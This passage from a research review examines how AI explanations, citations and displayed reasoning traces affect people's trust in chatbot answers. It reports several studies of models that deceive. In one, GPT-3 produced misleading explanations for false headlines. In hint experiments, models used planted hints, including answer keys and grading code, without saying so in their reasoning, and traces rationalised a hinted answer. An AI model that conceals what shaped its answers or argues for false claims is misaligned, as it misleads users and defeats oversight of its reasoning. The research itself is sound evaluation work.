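People who saw only an answer followed wrong answers more often than right ones, because most people guess wrong on these questions. Explanations without links raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong answers by 4.6. The researchers conclude that explanations increase both appropriate reliance and over-reliance. The evidence is stronger for right answers, because a 4.6-point difference between groups of this size, taken alone, could be due to chance.

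The ratings show more clearly that people could not tell good explanations from bad ones. On a seven-point scale for how well Theta had justified its answer, explanations scored 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Explanations also reduced the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question, from 71% to 28% when Theta was right and from 65% to 28% when it was wrong.

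Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which is about half. People followed 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3% of those with a consistent one. The researchers found these contradictions in ChatGPT's text rather than planting them, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

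### Explanations for false headlines

A model that can argue for either answer can also help someone spread false claims. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing*, tested this on 1,192 people. Each person rated either news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict on each one and could then revise the rating. About half of the verdicts were wrong. Half of the participants saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while the rest also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an older language model.

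The researchers had GPT-3 complete the phrases "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because" several times for each statement. They ranked the completions automatically and checked them by hand. The experiment therefore tested selected explanations. This is realistic for a propagandist, who can choose the best of many attempts, but less so for an ordinary chatbot error.

A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. The verdict therefore caused most of the harm, and the explanation increased both effects by more than 40%.

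Danry and colleagues also found that misleading explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did, though they had not planned this comparison in advance. They suggest that false explanations may be more novel or emotional, as false news often is. The way they measured change may explain the result more simply. They counted how far a rating moved in either direction, and someone who already rates a true headline at 4.5 can move only half a point towards "true" but 3.5 points towards "false". If people's first guesses were often roughly right, misleading explanations could move their ratings further than honest ones could.

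Misleading explanations were less effective when they were logically invalid, meaning that they would not support the verdict even if they were true. For example, one false headline stated that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive healthcare, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". GPT-3 supported it by claiming that the organisation was launching a bus tour. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the explanation was invalid, but the effect on true headlines was not statistically significant. The published version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), also reports that people found logically invalid explanations less credible.

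Readers need to know a subject to spot a false premise, though not to spot a gap in an argument. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline were, if anything, more likely to believe a false one after a misleading explanation. One of the researchers' trivia examples apparently contains an error. It classifies "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the correct explanation, that the box is bright orange, as deceptive. This error does not affect the results above, which come from the news headlines.

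### What the model's confidence shows and users do not see

A language model's output probabilities can help show when its answer may be wrong, but its written explanations seldom convey this information. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured this difference in experiments with 301 people and three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o).

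For multiple-choice questions, the researchers defined the model's confidence as the probability it gave to the letter of its chosen answer. For trivia questions with short answers, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true". Participants saw the question, the answer and an explanation, but not the model's confidence, and estimated how likely the answer was to be correct. The researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, so the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly.

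One way to evaluate a measure of confidence is to test how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. The test is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This happens half the time with a useless measure and every time with a perfect one.

| Model and type of question | Model's own confidence | Users' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75.1% | 58.9% |
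| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 74.6% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 78.1% | 59.2% |

After reading the explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling which answers were right. The models' probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones considerably better, though far from perfectly.

The other measure, expected calibration error, compares confidence with actual accuracy. The researchers sort answers into groups $B_m$ by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps in proportion to group size:

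$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Suppose a user is 90% confident in 60 answers, of which 36 are right, and 50% confident in 40 answers, of which 20 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.3 and 0, so the error is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.18. The error was much larger for users than for the models. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because users overestimated the answers' accuracy. Users who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly did about as badly as everyone else.

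Longer explanations made the overconfidence worse. In a second set of experiments, participants saw explanations of three lengths. The long ones, written without instructions about length, had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. For the short ones (24 to 34 words), the researchers told the models to use as few words as possible. The shortest gave no reasons, only a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". Participants were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in those with only the statement. But the longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with only the statement, a difference that the researchers' analysis suggests was due to chance.

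These figures are low partly because the researchers assigned the phrases "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" without regard to the model's confidence. People responded strongly to the wording, so the researchers reanalyzed only the answers in which the phrase happened to match the model's confidence. In these cases, users' confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. However, no participant used a chatbot whose wording consistently matched its confidence, so the experiment does not show how people would respond to one over time.

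Better-calibrated confidence did not improve people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right in 39% of those cases. As with Bansal's adaptive explanations, doubting an answer did not reliably lead people to the right one.

Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why explanations sound more certain than the probabilities warrant. Training on human preferences may reward long, convincing text. Alternatively, once a model has written an answer, the most likely continuation may be text that supports it. They did not test either idea.

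### Links to sources

In Kim's experiment, links alone raised agreement with Theta by 6.2 points when it was right and lowered agreement by 10 points when it was wrong. Explanations alone did not have both effects. A link leads to evidence that the chatbot did not write, so a user can discover that the answer is false even if the explanation is consistent and well written. An explanation without sources can reveal a contradiction or a gap in the logic, but the reader has to trust the chatbot's factual claims or check them elsewhere.

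Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked reached the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but did not click and 19.5% when there were no links. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this difference may be because more careful people clicked. The protection was also weak, since 63% of those who clicked still gave the wrong answer. People who opened a link spent about two minutes on a question, compared with one minute for those who did not.

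Whether to show an explanation as well as links depends on how accurate the chatbot is. If it is right in a share $m$ of cases, and people follow right and wrong answers at the rates in the table, their accuracy in per cent is

$$73.4\,m + 31.8\,(1-m)$$

with links alone and

$$79.9\,m + 23.1\,(1-m)$$

with links and explanations. The two are equal when $m$ is about 57%. For a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, people would score about 69% with links alone and 74% with both. The explanation would improve average accuracy by making people agree more, while leaving them more exposed to the remaining errors. This calculation assumes that people would treat a more accurate chatbot as they treated Theta, which the experiment did not test. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that 50% accuracy is much worse than that of leading models.

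The links in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested invented and broken references as well as valid ones. They showed 4,927 people, a representative sample of American adults, answers from Google's AI Overviews on nine topics, including gun control, inflation and vaccines. Adding references raised people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. It made no difference whether the references were valid, invented or broken.

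The effect was statistically significant for only three of the nine topics. People with references also clicked more and spent longer on the answers, so references encouraged some scrutiny. But this scrutiny evidently did not lower trust in the answers with bad references. The experiment also included a text that Google displays to explain how its AI search works and its advantages and drawbacks. On average, this text did not affect trust, though it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI.

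Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested irrelevant links more directly. They had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw one or five citations that a search engine had found for the answer. Others saw citations taken at random from answers to earlier participants' questions. Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five.

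The paper reports that even random citations increased trust, but the effect appears to have been small. Citations in general added 0.39 points, but random ones added 0.27 less, a gain of about 0.13. The analysis also treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, so its results look more certain than they are. Li and Aral's much larger experiment is better evidence that bad references can raise trust.

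Ding and colleagues also recorded whether people moved the mouse over a citation, which showed its web address. People did this for only 9.8% of the answers with citations. When they checked random citations this way, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations. Even the relevant citations were post-hoc, because the search engine looked for them after the chatbot had written its answer. They could help a user check the answer but did not show where the chatbot had found it.

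These experiments suggest that a visible link makes an answer look better supported, and that reading a good link can show someone that the answer is wrong. In Kim's experiment, links alone raised the rating of Theta's justification for its wrong answers from 2.81 to 3.90, although people followed those answers less often. A company that measures only trust would have little reason to check whether its links work.

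### PaperTrail: lower trust, unchanged reliance

An ordinary link may lead to a 15-page document in which the reader has to find the relevant sentence. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), a research tool for asking questions about scientific papers, tries to make this easier by splitting both the papers and the chatbot's answer into single claims and matching them. Users can click on a claim in the answer to see the matching claim and evidence from a paper. The tool also flags evidence that the papers do not seem to support, and uses red cards to list relevant claims that the answer left out.

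The researchers tested PaperTrail with 26 NASA scientists and engineers. Each edited two drafts of about 300 words that a language model had written about papers on Mars exploration. They could question the model about the papers, using PaperTrail for one draft and a simpler interface for the other. The simpler interface also showed source passages from the papers, so the study compared two ways of showing evidence.

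| Measure | Simpler interface | PaperTrail | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Reliance on the draft (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.313 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.525 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |

Trust fell by about half a point (t(25) = 2.61, d = 0.44, a medium effect). The researchers measured reliance as the share of the draft that survived editing. They counted the fewest word changes needed to turn the draft into the final text, divided that number by the length of the longer text and subtracted the result from 1. A score of 1 means that the person changed nothing of substance.

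Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest three reasons why people trusted the model less but did not edit more. Learning a complicated interface may have distracted people from the writing. The tool's openness may have made people trust the system as a whole, which offset their doubts about the model. Or PaperTrail may have raised trust for some people and lowered it for others, so that opposite changes in editing cancelled out.

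The results best support the explanation about attention. Participants found PaperTrail harder to use, and it took around 90 seconds to process a new question, while the instructions suggested about 20 minutes per draft. More than half complained about the lack of time. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". The study cannot test whether people trusted the whole system more, because the questionnaire covered only the model. Trust ratings were about equally spread out with both interfaces (standard deviations of 1.24 and 1.22), which is probably evidence against the idea that PaperTrail divided people into two camps. However, reliance scores varied more with PaperTrail (0.29 against 0.21), so the idea remains possible.

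The two measures also concern different texts. PaperTrail annotated the model's answers to questions, whereas the reliance score measures changes to a draft participants already had. A participant could find faults in the answers and still think the draft was acceptable. The score also cannot distinguish participants who checked the draft carefully and found nothing to change from those who never read it.

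The study had only 26 participants, so the size of these effects is uncertain. The reported statistics imply that trust could plausibly have fallen by anywhere from about 0.1 to 1 point. The range for reliance depends on how strongly people's two scores were correlated. With a moderate correlation of 0.5, the data would fit anything from a fall of about 0.1 to a rise of about 0.1. A fall of 0.1 would matter in practice, because it would mean that people rewrote 37% of the draft instead of 27%. PaperTrail therefore probably lowered stated trust in this setting, but the study does not show that reliance stayed the same.

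The researchers excluded another 12 people who completed the study, for example because they had rushed through it or had given up on the slow system. Excluding them is reasonable for testing whether the tool works for people who use it, but it makes the results weaker evidence of how busy researchers would behave. The study also did not measure whether the edited texts were accurate or whether the model deserved less trust. A red card does not necessarily indicate a fault, since any short answer has to leave out most of what four papers contain.

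## Reasoning traces shown to users

A reasoning trace is more likely than an explanation written afterwards to show how a model reached its answer. A language model computes each piece of text from all the text before it, so a trace that comes before the answer is part of the input for computing that answer.

Traces also read like a person's rough notes. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reproduces one in which the model DeepSeek-R1 solves an integral. The model applies a rule, writes "But wait: Is that property always valid?" and then derives the rule again.

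But a trace can leave out things that shaped the answer, because the model also carries information forward in activations that never appear as words. The written steps may not match the computation, as with Haiku's account of its addition. According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show chatbot users what seem to be summaries instead of the traces themselves.

### Planted hints

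Researchers usually don't know everything that influenced an answer, so they plant an influence and look for it in the trace. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option, and keep the cases where the model switches to that option. They count a trace as faithful if it mentions the hint. Stricter tests also require the reasoning to rely on the hint.

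*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Miles Turpin and others found in 2023 that cues such as an answer from a supposed expert changed models' answers without appearing in the written reasoning.

Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which developers train to write long traces, in 2025. They used six kinds of hint:

- the user's own guess
- an earlier answer that the model had supposedly given
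- a black square that marked the right option in ten worked examples
- an answer key in the question's metadata
- a piece of grading code that contained the answer
- a message that gave the answer and said the model had gained unauthorised access to the system.

When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to answer a question, its reasoning trace mentioned the hint 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a longer trace is not necessarily more complete. In another experiment, training made a model exploit hints more often, but the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

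These percentages are corrected for chance, because models sometimes change their answers for unrelated reasons. Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions and, after seeing a hint, switches 30 answers to the hinted option and five to each of the other two. About five of the 30 probably switched by chance. If 15 of the 30 traces mention the hint, the corrected rate is 15 out of 25, or 60%, instead of 15 out of 30.

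The results depend heavily on the test, even for the same model. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, ran a similar experiment a few months before Chen's team. Young later tested 12 open-weight models.

| Test | Model | Traces that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek model without reasoning training | 7% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek-R1 | 59% |
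| Chen and others | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Young | DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% |
| Young | 12 models, lowest to highest | 39.7% to 89.9% |

Young's hints were more explicit than Chen's, which may have made models more likely to mention them. The results also depend on the scoring method. For traces where the hint was a professor's opinion, a language model that judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint counted 53.9% as faithful. A method that accepted any mention of the professor counted 97.3% of the same traces as faithful. In a companion paper, Young (2026) argues that faithfulness is therefore not an objective property of a model that a single number can express.

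Some of Young's findings matter more to ordinary users than the overall rates do. Models acknowledged the hint least often when it was an earlier answer (35.5%) or an expert's opinion (53.9%), and most often when it came from unauthorised access (79.4%). Ordinary users are much more likely to give a chatbot an opinion than information obtained without authorisation. A rough keyword search also found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers, so users who read only the final answer will often miss them.

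### Newer models and the case for traces

Anthropic's documentation for several newer Claude models said that hint tests no longer worked because the models rarely used the hints. But *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on*, a 2026 replication that used an automated research tool from the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that all 30 models it tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, still followed some wrong hints. Newer Claude models did so less than older ones. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them, but OpenAI exposes only summaries of these models' reasoning, which may have left out some mentions.

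In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) studied a more everyday influence, the user's own views. They asked 15 models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and gave them information about the user's politics or other preferences. When an answer matched the user's preference, they checked whether the trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

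Every model recorded such a decision less often, by 8 to 77 percentage points, when the information came from a tool, such as one that retrieves emails, than when the same text was in the user's message. Models also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material such as browsing history. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably eliminate the difference.

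Gema and colleagues counted only questions on which the model had stayed neutral without the extra information, but they did not test whether the information caused a particular answer. Each question had two sides, so some answers probably matched the user's view by coincidence. In those cases, there would have been no influence to record in the reasoning trace.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that hint tests overstate how often traces are unfaithful because they count incomplete traces as unfaithful. Any readable text must leave out most of a model's computation, and a trace that omits the hint may still describe steps the answer depends on. For some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint tests were faithful according to other tests. The paper also reports that hints can change an answer by changing the trace, even when the trace never mentions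 them.

Traces may be more reliable when the model needs them to solve the problem. Dhoot, in *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models and found that they often followed simple hints without acknowledging them, but hardly ever followed hints that required computation. In one trace, Claude Opus 4.8 first concludes that the answer should be A, then writes, "Let me reconsider the biology to justify D," which was the hinted answer.

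*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that reasoning can also be unfaithful on ordinary questions, without artificially planted hints. One sign is that a model gives arguments for contradictory answers, such as "yes" to whether river A is longer than river B and "yes" to whether B is longer than A.

Traces therefore show some of what influenced an answer, but not reliably all of it. A user has good grounds for suspicion if a trace includes a bad reason, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that no bad reason influenced the answer.

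### Five ways to present an exam answer

An unfaithful trace could still help people judge whether an answer is right. Palod and colleagues tested this with five groups of 25 high-school graduates. Each person saw eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, along with DeepSeek-R1's answers, half of which were wrong. The researchers wanted participants who could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents each time they were right.

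One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw either the full trace, a summary of the trace by GPT-4o-mini, a one-sided defence of the answer, or arguments for and against it. Another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the defences and the two-sided arguments afterwards.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | Accuracy of judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
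| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 57.3% | 53.8% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 64.5% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 58.5% | 56.2% |
| One-sided defence | 74.0% | 58.0% | 66.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 57.3% | 60.4% |

(Some accuracy figures differ by about a point from what the acceptance rates imply, apparently because the paper used slightly different sets of answers.)

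Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided defences are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept more answers, whether correct or not. They think only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

Their figures do not support this conclusion about traces. If traces only persuaded people, acceptance of right and wrong answers should have risen by similar amounts. With traces, acceptance of right answers rose by 14.6 points, while acceptance of wrong answers did not change. The gap between the two acceptance rates, which measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones, was 6 points when people saw only the answer and 21 points when they also saw either the trace or the two-sided arguments. Even the one-sided defence increased the gap to 16 points, although people who saw it also accepted slightly more wrong answers.

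The paper's own measure of false trust leads to the same result. It is the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

$$\text{false trust} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all answers accepted}}.$$

With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, false trust was 54.2 / (54.2 + 60.4) = 47.3% in the group that saw only the answer. It was 41.9% with traces, 43.6% with summaries, 43.9% with one-sided defences and 40.9% with arguments on both sides. False trust was therefore lower with all four kinds of explanation than with none, although the paper says that traces and post-hoc explanations "significantly increased" it.

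The paper gives no significance tests or margins of error, and the groups were small. Even if all the answers were independent, the 14.6-point rise with traces would have a margin of error of about 13 points. The 7.3-point fall in acceptance of wrong answers with two-sided arguments would have a margin of about 14 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The true margins are probably wider because each person judged eight answers. The results also depend heavily on four of the eight problems, which were the same for everyone.

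The experiment provides some evidence that traces helped people recognise right answers. It does not show that traces made wrong answers harder or easier to detect, or that two-sided arguments work better than traces.

### When a trace convinces

Another part of the data gives some support to the paper's concern about persuasion. After each judgement, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. The published percentages for the trace group imply the following counts.

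| Participant's view of the trace | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 55 of 62 | 43 of 51 |
| Not helpful | 20 of 38 | 11 of 49 |

When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 89% of the right answers and 84% of the wrong ones, so they could hardly tell the two apart. When they did not find it helpful, they accepted 53% of the right answers and 22% of the wrong ones. Most of the benefit of traces seems to have come from reasoning that failed to convince the reader. But participants rated the trace after deciding about the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

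By contrast, when participants found a two-sided argument helpful, they accepted 53 of 73 right answers (73%) and 30 of 66 wrong ones (45%). It seems people could feel they understood the reasoning and still reject the answer. This supports two-sided arguments better than the overall accuracy figures do, though it is still based on a small group.

Participants found full traces helpful in 56.5% of cases, compared with 83.0% for one-sided defences. DeepSeek V3 wrote the defences from only the question and DeepSeek-R1's answer, with no information about how DeepSeek-R1 had reached that answer. People's sense of understanding the model was therefore a poor guide to which text came from the model's own reasoning.

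Two-sided arguments also showed no advantage among people who could not solve a problem. They judged 58.9% of answers correctly with traces, 57.0% with summaries, 56.7% with two-sided arguments and 46.7% with the answer only. Two-sided arguments did best when people thought they might solve the problem with more time (64.0%, against 61.7% with traces). Differences this small do not show which format suits which reader.

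The two-sided arguments also had an obvious weakness, because DeepSeek V3 had to give reasons for and against every answer, even a correct one. When it argued against DeepSeek-R1's correct answer to the integral, it listed mistakes that someone might make, such as mishandling a substitution, but identified none in the solution. A reader who could not do the mathematics had to work out whether such objections were real. This may be why people accepted fewer right answers with two-sided arguments than with traces.

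The better format may also depend on how often the model is right. If it is right 90% of the time, the same acceptance rates would give 72% correct judgements with traces and 66% with arguments on both sides, while accepting every answer would give 90%. Two-sided arguments would still lead people to accept fewer wrong answers, which matters more if a wrong answer does serious harm. People would probably trust a more accurate model more with either format.

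*LLM4Trust* (2026) reports a larger benefit from step-by-step explanations. Twenty volunteers answered 12 questions that involved evaluating trust, with and without explanations from a language model. The explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. This suggests that written reasoning can be informative, but the sample was very small. If the model was usually right, people could also have improved just by following it.

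### Missing steps and confident wording

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, studied displayed reasoning more directly by planting errors in it. Each of 800 participants saw one picture with a short description of a situation, a model's reasoning about it and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers took reasoning by GPT-4V that they had checked for errors, left some of it unchanged, and altered the rest by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail.

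Participants first said whether the reasoning contained an error. They then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Reasoning shown | Said it contained an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
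| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People noticed most contradictions and invented details but overlooked about 60% of the missing steps. A missing step leaves nothing false on the page, so the reader has to realise what should have been there. Hint tests find a similar fault, since a coherent trace can still omit something that changed the answer. People often overlook a missing step in a short moral argument even when asked to look for errors, so they will probably also overlook an influence that a long technical trace omits. Park and colleagues found that missing steps were also the most common error in real reasoning by six models that process images and text.

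They conclude that people often decide how much to trust a system by whether they agree with its verdict, regardless of flaws in the reasoning. Agreement and trust were closely related, with a correlation of 0.82, but "regardless" is too strong because a contradiction lowered average trust by 0.9 points and an invented detail by 1.0. Participants who reported an error also tended to trust the system less, as careful readers should.

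The researchers also varied whether the reasoning used cautious words such as "might" and "possibly", moderate ones such as "likely", or confident ones such as "definitely" and "without doubt". Compared with moderate wording, confident wording lowered the odds that a participant would report an error by about 39%. If 60% of people would have reported an error with moderate wording, about 48% would do so with confident wording. Agreement and trust hardly changed.

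Confident wording may have made people less able to spot errors or just less willing to report them. People probably also find errors less often in everyday use than in the study, where they were asked to look. Since people disagree about moral questions, the results may not apply to mathematical or factual ones.

### The layout of the reasoning

Developers can also choose how to lay out a model's reasoning. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats that GPT-5 produced for arithmetic, factual and logic questions. The 50 participants, whom the researchers recruited in university classes, looked for errors in one problem presented in all six formats. Some versions contained a planted error. These are the results for four of the formats:

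| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms on correct reasoning | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

The most popular format was reasoning that began with a plan, but people found errors much more reliably in plain step-by-step reasoning. The largest group of participants (13 of 50) chose reasoning split into a series of smaller problems as the best format for locating errors, although that format produced the most false alarms.

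The false-alarm rates may depend on only a few answers. For instance, 7.7% and 20.8% would fit 2 of 26 and 5 of 24. The tasks were not fully comparable, because the researchers planted errors in factual questions only for the smaller-problems and template formats. Participants could also compare several versions of the same solution, which would make a planted error easier to spot than in a single chatbot trace.

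In Lim and colleagues' small sample, people found errors best in plain reasoning, which they also rated highest for ease of understanding (4.12 out of 5) and willingness to rely on it (4.04). Lim and colleagues nevertheless emphasise the mismatch between what people prefer and what helps them find errors.

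## Acceptance at work and in everyday use

In laboratory experiments, researchers usually show participants a system's answers, and participants choose only whether to follow each one, not whether to use the system. Reiter's argument is about whether professionals adopt a system and keep using it. A few studies address that question more directly because they record what employees, customers and chatbot users did when they used systems for their own purposes.

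### Two algorithms at a fashion retailer

Tapestry, the company behind Coach and Kate Spade, employs allocators who decide how many of each product to send to each shop. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) compared two algorithms that advised the allocators. Brown describes both in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*. One was a weighted average of sales in the previous three weeks, which anyone can work out by hand. The other was a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales, along with information such as promotions and holidays. Allocators made half of their decisions with advice from each algorithm.

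An invented example shows what an allocator can do with the simple rule. Suppose a shop sold 12, 10 and 4 handbags in the last three weeks, and the weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, with the most recent week counting most. The algorithm recommends

$$0.2 \times 12 + 0.3 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 4 = 7.4,$$

or about 7 handbags. An allocator who had planned to send 11 can see that last week's poor sales explain the difference. If they think rain kept customers away, they will probably send 11 anyway. The machine-learning model might also recommend 7, but the allocator would have no calculation to argue with.

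Allocators accepted more advice from the machine-learning model than from the simple algorithm and got better results with it, although the two algorithms performed similarly. When allocators overruled the simple algorithm, shops ran out of stock more often, sold fewer items and earned less revenue. One would expect the opposite if seeing how a system works made people trust it and therefore use it.

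To find out why, the researchers held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made allocation decisions. They propose two reasons. The first is "overconfident troubleshooting", in which people reject advice because they believe they understand the process behind it better than they do. Allocators often made up stories to connect the simple algorithm's inputs with its recommendations, and then overruled it because of those stories. The second is social proof. Allocators knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the machine-learning model, which reassured them when they were unsure.

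The second reason makes the experiment harder to interpret. The algorithms differed in how easily staff could follow them, in the data they used and in whether staff knew that colleagues had worked on them. Because these all changed together, the experiment cannot show how much interpretability alone mattered. DeStefano et al. attribute the result to the combination of colleagues' involvement and a model that nobody could interrogate. The simple algorithm might have done much better if colleagues had also helped to build it.

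The difference in data matters too, because allocators must sometimes have been right to overrule the algorithm. An allocator who knew about a coming promotion had good reason to send more than a three-week average suggested. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment*, which studies similar decisions in grocery shops, borrows a distinction from Sun and colleagues, that people may depart from an algorithm's advice because they have information it lacks or because they cannot understand the advice. Interpretability ought to help in both cases, by showing people what the algorithm leaves out and by clearing up confusion. But Tapestry's allocators also departed from advice because they wrongly thought they had understood it, and the worse results suggest that these mistakes outweighed the benefit of their private knowledge.

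*Explainability’s Gain is Optimality’s Loss?* (2022) reports a related problem from another field experiment. When explanations listed the features behind a prediction, decision-makers read them as claims about causes and mixed in their prior beliefs. This led to confirmation bias and affected their confidence in some predictions more than in others. Such explanations could make people more likely to accept advice they already agreed with and less likely to accept advice that surprised them, whether or not the advice was good.

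The retail experiment's results don't transfer easily to text models. Neither algorithm wrote text, and the simple one had no added explanation because its rule was easy to follow. An allocator could work out that the simple algorithm would have recommended about 10 handbags if the shop had sold 10 the week before. A chatbot's written rationale gives reasons for one answer but doesn't give the user a rule for calculating the next.

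However, overconfident troubleshooting only requires people to *believe* that they understand, and a fluent rationale can easily create that belief. How they act on that belief may depend on how much they know. Tapestry's allocators were experienced, and both algorithms gave advice that conflicted with their initial judgement. People who ask a chatbot an obscure factual question have little knowledge to check its answer against, and in most of the chatbot experiments explanations made them agree with it more. Lawyers or doctors might therefore respond to a text model's advice more as Tapestry's allocators did, but the retail experiment only suggests this.

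### Jokes for other people

In *Making sense of recommendations* (Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, 2019), explanation did raise acceptance of a recommender system that predicts which jokes a person will find funny from their ratings of a few others. Cass Sunstein described one of the tests in a 2016 Valley News column. At a museum in Chicago, 61 pairs of visitors, mostly friends or relatives, rated the same 12 jokes. Each person then saw four of their partner's ratings and predicted the other eight. The recommender, which drew on ratings from 454 people, predicted those eight ratings more accurately than the partners did. Its advantage was not necessarily large. *It's No Joke*, a blog post quoting a Forbes article, gives figures of 61% for the algorithm and 57% for people in a test with 75 pairs.

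People were nevertheless reluctant to rely on the recommender system, partly because they thought a human's reasoning was easier to understand. A fuller explanation of how the system worked made them more willing to accept it. Yeomans and colleagues conclude that recommender systems need to be understood as well as accurate.

The belief that human recommendations are easier to understand may be an illusion. Someone who picks a joke for a friend probably can't say how they chose it, just as Reiter can't explain how he recognises his son. People may hold algorithms to a standard they don't apply to one another. If so, a short, general account of the method might be enough to remove the objection, even if it doesn't explain any particular recommendation.

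That would also help to reconcile the joke study with the retail one. Knowing that a system compares your ratings with those of hundreds of other people gives you a reason to think the method is sensible, but it does not let you recalculate a recommendation and find fault with it, as Tapestry's allocators could. The joke study is the cleaner test of explanation because it did not compare two different algorithms. However, a bad joke has no serious consequences, and trying a recommender once for a researcher is not the same as adopting it.

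### Investment advice with and without reasons

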